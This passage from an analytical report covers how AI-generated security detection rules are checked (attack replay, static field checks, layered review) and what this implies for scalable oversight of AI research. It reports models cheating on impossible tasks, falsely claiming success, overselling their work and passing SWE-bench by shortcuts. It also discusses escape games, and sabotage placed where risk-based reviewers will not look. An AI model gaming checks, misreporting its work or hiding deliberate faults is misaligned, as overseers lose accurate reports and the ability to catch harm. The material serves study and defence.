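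Using an old file or letting traffic through prevents an outage, but it can hide the failure. An old bot file may miss new bots, and unchecked traffic raises no alerts. A team that chooses these options needs a separate alarm for outdated files and checks that are not running.

### Replaying attacks on a schedule

A team can check that a released rule still works by carrying out the attack it is meant to detect and waiting for the alert. fwd:cloudsec's *Lessons From Building a Cloud Attack Simulation Program* (2026) summarises a conference talk by an engineer at the data company Confluent. His or her team chose this method because it otherwise got no feedback after releasing a rule. The team started with Threatest, an open-source tool that pairs each simulated attack with the alert it should raise, and extended it to work with their own SIEM and attacks.

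Baltman, in *Build an automated detection testing framework with GitLab CI/CD and Duo*, describes a similar system at the software company GitLab. Every week it schedules each test for a random time. Shortly before a test, it registers the alerts that should fire. Then, on GitLab's staging servers, it does something an intruder might do, such as resetting an administrator's password. It matches the resulting alerts to the test by their time, the account or address involved, and the rule that fired, so responders don't treat the drill as a real attack. If one of the registered alerts doesn't arrive, the system messages the team.

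Copying recorded attack logs into the SIEM would be simpler, but it would not test the transfer of logs from the machine to the SIEM, which Baltman considers one of the most error-prone stages. GitLab's method tests that transfer for staging servers, but it could miss a log that has stopped arriving only from production servers.

A team that tests a rule once each week at a random time will detect a break after about four days on average and two weeks at most. Baltman notes that without such tests, the team learned of a broken rule only when an incident occurred without the expected alert.

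SCYTHE's *How to Continuously Validate Your SIEM Detection Rules* gives results from a first full run on 57 rules, each matched by hand to an attack that should trigger it. Seven rules (12%) that the team had assumed worked did not fire, including some for stolen passwords and for intruders moving between machines. SCYTHE sells attack simulation, and one run on 57 rules is weak evidence about how common the problem is elsewhere.

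Replay also takes more work as rules accumulate. A generator that writes 500 rules every working day produces about 125,000 in a year. Testing each with its own attack once a week would take almost 18,000 attacks a day, or about 12 a minute. A single attack can test several rules, which reduces the number of attacks needed, but a team may still have to replay attacks less often for its less important rules.

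GitLab's engineers have an AI assistant draft the test attacks from one-line descriptions. If a drafted attack does nothing, no alert arrives and the team investigates. But an attack that shares a mistake with the rule still triggers the alert, so the test doesn't reveal the mistake.

### Finding dead rules without an attack

A program can find some dead rules with less effort by reading them. In *Schrödinger's Detection*, a talk at the cloud-security conference fwd:cloudsec, Rajendran (2026) described a Sigma rule for detecting intruders who give themselves extra permissions in AWS. The rule was in a working SIEM for nine months and looked healthy, but it could not fire because it named a field that does not exist in CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity.

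Rajendran, a detection engineer at Meta, calls such cases "zombie" rules. To find them, Rajendran's team built a database of more than 400 verified CloudTrail log formats and sigma-lens, an open-source program that analyses rule quality. A program can check each field in a rule against such a database and report any that don't exist, including those an AI model has invented.

The team ran sigma-lens on more than 2,000 cloud rules from two public collections and found significant defects in one in three. Not all of the defective rules were dead, because the defects also included logic that missed 80% of realistic attack variants. Conference Intel's *Schrödinger's Detection* (2026), an AI-written review of the talk, mentions eight verified finds among 3,000 rules and describes these as thin support for an estimate that 20% to 30% of rules in use are affected.

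A program can check field names in 125,000 rules far more easily than a team can replay 125,000 attacks. But a rule can use a field that exists in AWS's format and still fail, because the organisation never collects that log or because the rule looks for the wrong value in the field. Replaying attacks can expose both faults, so a team could check the field names in every rule first, then replay attacks against the rules that pass.

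### All the checks together

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 rules, 50 of them faulty. Tests catch 70% of the faulty rules, leaving 15. An AI reviewer catches half of those, leaving 7.5. People then read a random tenth of the remaining rules and catch 70% of the faulty ones they read, which removes about half a faulty rule.

Write F for the number of faulty rules, t for the share that tests catch, and a for the share of the rest that the AI reviewer catches. With h for the share of rules that people read and d for the share of faults they notice,

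faulty rules released = F(1 − t)(1 − a)(1 − hd)

= 50 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.93 ≈ 7.0

These rates are invented, and the formula leaves out the sound rules that each check wrongly rejects. It does show how much each change would help:

| Change | Faulty rules released |
|---|---|
| No change | 7.0 |
| Tests catch 80% | 4.7 |
| AI reviewer catches 60% of the rest | 5.6 |
| People read 20% | 6.5 |
| People notice 80% of faults | 6.9 |
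| People read the riskiest tenth, which contains half the remaining faulty rules | 4.9 |
| People read every remaining rule | 2.3 |
| Generator writes 25 faulty rules instead of 50 | 3.5 |
| AI reviewer catches 20% of the faults that tests miss | 11.2 |
| AI reviewer catches none of the faults that tests miss | 14.0 |

Reading every rule leaves the fewest faults, but at 18 rules a day it would take one expert about 53 working days, compared with five for the sample. Among improvements of ten percentage points, better tests help most. Raising the share of faults they catch from 70% to 80% removes a third of their misses, while raising the AI reviewer's share from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of its misses. But gains may get harder as the share rises, so the better investment depends on what each improvement costs.

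A team can also badly overestimate its AI reviewer if the reviewer and the tests tend to miss the same faults. A reviewer that catches half of all faulty rules might catch only 20% of those that get past the tests, and the team would then release 11 faulty rules instead of seven. To get the right catch rate, the team has to measure the reviewer on faults that the tests missed.

The human sample removes few faults, so it is mainly useful for estimating how many faulty rules get past the tests and the AI reviewer, which takes several batches. People would read about 96 rules and have roughly a 60% chance of noticing no faults. The team couldn't distinguish seven faulty rules from 11 using one such sample. If people noticed five faults over ten similar batches, the team could estimate that about seven faulty rules per batch were getting through, with a 95% interval from about two to 17.

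A single sample can still reveal a sudden, large failure. If a change to the generator made half its rules faulty, 75 of the 500 would pass the tests and the AI reviewer. People reading a tenth of the remaining rules would notice about five faulty ones and could stop the batch before release.

Deployment would reveal some of the seven faulty rules in the original example. Suppose three raise many false alarms, two can't fire because their logs never reach the SIEM, and two match only the attack they were written from. A trial run would probably reveal the three noisy rules within days, and replaying an attack for each rule would reveal the two that can't fire. The two narrow rules would pass a replay of the original attack, so the team would have to replay variants to find them.

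## What bulk security output shows about scalable oversight

AI models also write research papers, analyses and safety arguments (cases for believing that an AI system is safe to use) faster than experts can read them. If the checks that work for patches and detection rules also worked for these, people could supervise far more AI output than they can read. For that to happen, checking a piece of work must take less effort than producing it, programs must be able to do much of the checking, and people must be able to measure how often the checks fail. Each condition holds for only some security artifacts.

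### The cost of checking

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher now at Anthropic, has long argued that checking work is easier than producing it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) applied the idea to academic research, and audience members offered counterexamples.

In security, whether checking is faster than writing depends on whether a person or a model does the writing. A person might need an hour to write a detection rule that an expert can review in 20 minutes. A model writes the rule in seconds, so reviewing it takes longer than writing it. Checking stays quick only when it needs no expert, as when a program replays an exploit or a solver searches for a forbidden connection.

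A team can also save money by choosing when to check. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which a model scored its own possible next steps while doing programming tasks. Checking every step multiplied the total cost by 2.32, and the model solved 76.0% of the tasks. Checking only when the model was about to finish, which was 4% of steps, multiplied the cost by 1.29, and the model solved 76.6%. Checking at regular intervals worked less well. Checking only at the end may be worse for a long research project, because an early mistake can waste days of work before anyone checks.

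### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Leike divides tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), defines a crisp task as one with clear criteria, so that experts reliably agree on which answers are right. Proving a theorem is an example. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, for instance about what a research paper implies. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they couldn't write down a rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

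Security questions differ in how clear the criterion is, and also in whether anybody can observe the answer:

| Question | Clear criterion? | Can anyone find out the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Does this patch stop this exploit? | Yes | Yes, by running the exploit |
| Can any guest reach the server? | Yes | Yes, by proof |
| Does this rule catch the attacks that people will launch? | Mostly | Only for attacks that somebody tries or discovers |
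| Is this exclusion worth the attacks it might hide? | No | Partly |
| Is this AI system safe enough to release? | No | Partly, and perhaps too late |

Most experts shown a missed event would agree on whether a detection rule should have caught it, but usually nobody sees the event. For safety arguments, observations are also missing and the criterion is unclear, so success in checking patches is weak evidence that the same checks would work for safety arguments.

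### Why no single check is enough

Programs can do a lot of checking, but in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team, which builds Alibaba's AI models, argues that no fixed check can guide a model indefinitely. The team trains coding agents by rewarding work that passes automatic checks. People rarely state everything they want, so each check measures a substitute for it, and training teaches the model to exploit any difference between the two.

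The team wants a check that is cheap enough to use in bulk, covers what the user wants, and resists gaming. It rates the usual options this way:

| Check | Cheap in bulk | Covers what the user wants | Resists gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Yes | Only a thin layer | Fairly well |
| Language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human expert | No | Yes | Yes |

The security evidence suggests that the last two rows are too optimistic. RuleForge's judge was mediocre even at predicting precision, and human experts miss more faults when faults are rare or when an AI has wrongly cleared them.

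For ordinary programming tasks, the Qwen team added two checks to its test suites. An AI agent checked whether each training task had clear instructions and suitable tests, and a monitor examined how the model reached its solution. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the model passed by a shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If these two shares make up all the passes, the overall pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, and anyone watching only that rate would have thought the model had become worse. If the same kind of monitor also did the counting, though, any shortcut it couldn't recognise would have counted as a legitimate solution.

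The agent that examined the tasks was better at judging whether instructions were clear (best F1 of 0.95 against human labels) than whether the tests matched them (0.81). It reached 0.81 when it also saw examples and the correct patch, which a team facing a new problem doesn't have. Tasks that the model never solved were much more likely to be badly specified, so when output fails a check, the check is sometimes wrong.

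It is less clear how far the argument applies beyond training. A security team that buys a rule generator doesn't train it on the team's own checks, so there is less pressure to exploit them. Some pressure remains if the team regenerates a rule until it passes, because this selects for flaws the checks don't detect. The Qwen team also appeals to Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can correctly answer a nontrivial question about the behaviour of every possible program. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs or simple artifacts like the three-rule firewall, but someone still has to specify the right property.

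### Measuring failures safely

Security testers can deliberately cause the failure they worry about by launching an attack in a virtual machine. This test is safe and fairly direct, although real attackers may use other methods.

Griffin (2026) argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that people often have to choose between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, a developer training an AI to make money could have it trade with pretend money, trade with real money, or run a company. Each successive option measures the goal more directly and carries more risk, but the developer could usually try again even if the company failed. The most direct test of whether a very powerful AI is aligned (whether it pursues the goals people intended) is to deploy it. If it is not aligned, there might be no second attempt. Griffin suggests that this lack of safe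 feedback may be part of what makes a task fuzzy.

Researchers therefore rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much those reveal about the system they care about. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research, unlike most sciences, can't rely on later experiments to expose earlier mistakes, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Some security failures also cause harm before the error is corrected, though on a smaller scale. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but that didn't restart the machines that had already crashed.

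Safety arguments also have to combine many findings, while a reviewer can often judge a detection rule by itself. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a system is safe, and five studies each make safety three times as likely relative to danger. If the studies are independent, the odds become 3⁵ to 1, or 243 to 1, and the chance of danger is 0.4%. But suppose all five rely on one assumption about how models behave, and there is a 20% chance that the assumption is false and the studies show nothing. The chance of danger is then

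0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%

Even if every study were sound within its own assumptions, the conclusion could still be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when copies of one model do the research, because the copies share training as well as assumptions. Checking studies one at a time, as a team checks rules, would not reveal the overconfidence.

### AI research as a comparison

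AI research includes both crisp and fuzzy work. Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one that they had not seen. In the human-designed method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the agents' best attempt achieved 15% of that method's improvement, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars of computing time. The agents' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully match it.

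Epoch could detect the exaggeration because anyone can measure the improvement again. Someone who had only the write-ups would have had a harder time. People who use research often rely on the write-up, whereas a security team can ignore a model's explanation of a detection rule and run the rule.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on more open-ended work. The agents received the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both. A second model, in a different setup, failed in the same ways.

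Some of the failures would have been easy to catch automatically. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the same team, notes that the agents broke explicit limits on the length of the paper and the time spent exploring. Catching others required expertise. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing, responded unimaginatively to flaws in the research design and failed to abandon dead ends. Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and reviewers who have already answered a question may judge a different approach harshly. But the agents finished the engineering and did poor research, which is what one would expect if passing checks on code is weak evidence that a study is valuable.

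The original authors could review the papers with relatively little effort because they had already done the work. *benchmarking real work* suggests applying this to software by having engineers grade an AI's attempt at a job they have just finished themselves. This is a good way to test a generator, much like replaying a known attack, but it can't check new research because nobody has done that work before.

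These results may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Even so, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's benchmark index, met Epoch's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's work.

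AI models seem to exaggerate most often when their work is hardest to check. Drawing on its author's experience, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. They also expect training on human approval to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. If so, a team that reviews only a sample of such work will tend to overestimate its quality.

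### Judging code by its results

A researcher who can't read all the generated code could run it, look at the results and have the model fix whatever seems wrong. A critic of this approach argued in August 2026 that it can't make code trustworthy unless people also understand the code. Repeated fixes remove only the errors that show up in the results. Researchers also investigate disappointing results more than pleasing ones, so an error that makes a method look good is more likely to go unnoticed.

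A bug in a scoring program can give some training methods too many points. The code still runs and passes its tests, so the researcher may adopt a poor method and discard better ones. Bowkis and colleagues list writing code for an experiment as a crisp task, though they acknowledge it involves many judgement calls. A critic replies that code for programming competitions is crisp because the competition supplies a checker, while an experiment usually has none. The critic wants experts to review the most important code even if this slows automation down, and sees the slower pace as an advantage.

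Leike is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, but argues that much alignment research has measurable goals. One measure is the performance gap recovered, the share of the gap between a weak supervisor's performance and a strong model's full ability that a training method closes. Where the models' judgement is poor, researchers could have them try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results. When a commenter worried about errors shared by many copies of a model, Leike agreed that this was a concern, but expected people to keep evaluating the important results and to correct such errors by changing the prompts. He also thought that most small judgement calls in research matter little.

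Replication is a good defence against chance results, but copies of one model could repeat the same scoring bug. Human evaluation of the results helps only if the bug leaves some sign in them. Another commenter objected that researchers can compute the performance gap recovered without capturing the problem they really want to solve.

The Bun port gives some support to both sides. Its engineer used tests to get the translated code working after reading only part of it, and users later found regressions. But the expected results came from the old program, and a new experiment has no older version to compare with.

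Understanding the code also has limits. It would not reveal missing data, as with the Windows Defender rule, and teams don't have time to read everything. For the scoring bug, a researcher could borrow an idea from mutation testing and give the scoring program a method known to be useless. If the method gets a high score, the program is wrong. This test takes much less time than reading all the code, but it catches only errors that affect the chosen example. Experts would still need to read the code that decides what counts as success.

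### When the model is more capable than its overseer

Unlike most detection rules, some AI output is too difficult for its overseer to judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with four games between a model acting as overseer and another trying to defeat it. They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

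p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Each model also had a general rating, taken from a public ranking of chatbots. The researchers fitted lines to show how skill at each role rose with general ability, then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating were 400 points higher:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate between two models | 51.7% |
| Finding the secret opponent in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
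| Spotting a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI's escape in a role-played story | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time in debate, so the debate figure is less impressive than it looks beside the others. The trend in debate is more encouraging, because more capable judges did better on three of four sets of questions, while more capable debaters were no better at winning judges over. In the programming game, general ability helped the model hiding the fault more than the one looking for it, because stronger models more often produced a working fault, though their working faults were no harder to spot.

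A weak overseer could also supervise a slightly stronger model, which would then supervise a stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed. In the simplest version of the researchers' theory, general ability helps both roles equally. Let D be the total gap, n the number of steps and A the overseer's advantage when both sides are equally capable. The chance of success is then

P = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

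For a gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Steps | No advantage (A = 0) | Advantage of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

Intermediate overseers help here only if the oversight game already favours the overseer. In security, the overseer often has such an advantage, which may be a known exploit, a trusted older program or tests that the generator hasn't seen. Someone checking a new safety argument may have none of these.

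The percentages are uncertain because Engels and colleagues used older models, told them to deceive, and relied on simplified games. The faults hidden in programs were often obvious to people, and the multi-step estimates assume that failures at different steps are independent. The study gives stronger evidence that the design of a check matters than that oversight would fail 90% of the time.

Debate could suit bulk output because the debaters use computing time, and a person might have to settle only the point in dispute. For a patch, that point could be whether PHP should still accept `range(9.9, '0')`. But a debater might bury an error in an argument too long to check. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) mentions recent theoretical work on the conditions under which debate remains reliable despite such arguments. Another difficulty, raised by Bowkis and colleagues,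 is that debate normally breaks a claim into a chain of deductions, while a safety assessment has to combine uncertain findings that may all be wrong for the same reason. They say existing methods don't handle this well.

### Faults placed on purpose

Most of the faults described so far were accidents or careless shortcuts. A model could also insert a fault deliberately, because somebody had tampered with the model or because training had given it goals its developers did not intend. A deliberate fault may look the same as an accidental one. The stray word that disabled a Splunk rule in 2024 was apparently an editing mistake, but a saboteur could have added the same word.

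A random sample can still bound the number of deliberate faults, because an artifact's chance of selection doesn't depend on why it is faulty. The team has to draw the sample after the artifacts are finished, in a way the generator can't predict. Reviewers may catch disguised faults less often than accidental ones, so a bound based on the catch rate for accidental faults may be too low. Even with perfect reviewers, reading a random tenth of the output leaves a 90% chance of missing any particular fault, and one severe fault may be enough to compromise a system.

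Choosing artifacts by risk is more vulnerable, because a model that can anticipate the rule can put its faults where nobody looks. Suppose ten of 1,000 rules are faulty, an expert reads 100 and notices 70% of the faults in them. If the faults are accidental, half are in the riskiest tenth. If they are deliberate, none are:

| How the expert chooses 100 rules | Accidental faults caught | Deliberate faults caught |
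|---|---|---|
| All from the riskiest tenth | 3.5 | 0 |
| Half from the riskiest tenth, half from the rest | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| All at random | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Splitting the sample means the expert misses almost half the accidental faults they would otherwise catch, but has some chance of finding deliberate ones.

Deliberate faults also make the catch rates of other checks less informative. Tests that catch 70% of accidental faults might catch none that a model has designed to pass them, and an AI reviewer might likewise miss every deliberate fault if the model can predict the reviewer's behavior. Proof is less affected, because a firewall that admits guests violates a specification that excludes them, whether the rules are in the wrong order by accident or on purpose. But if the model also wrote the specification, it could have left out the requirement to exclude guests.
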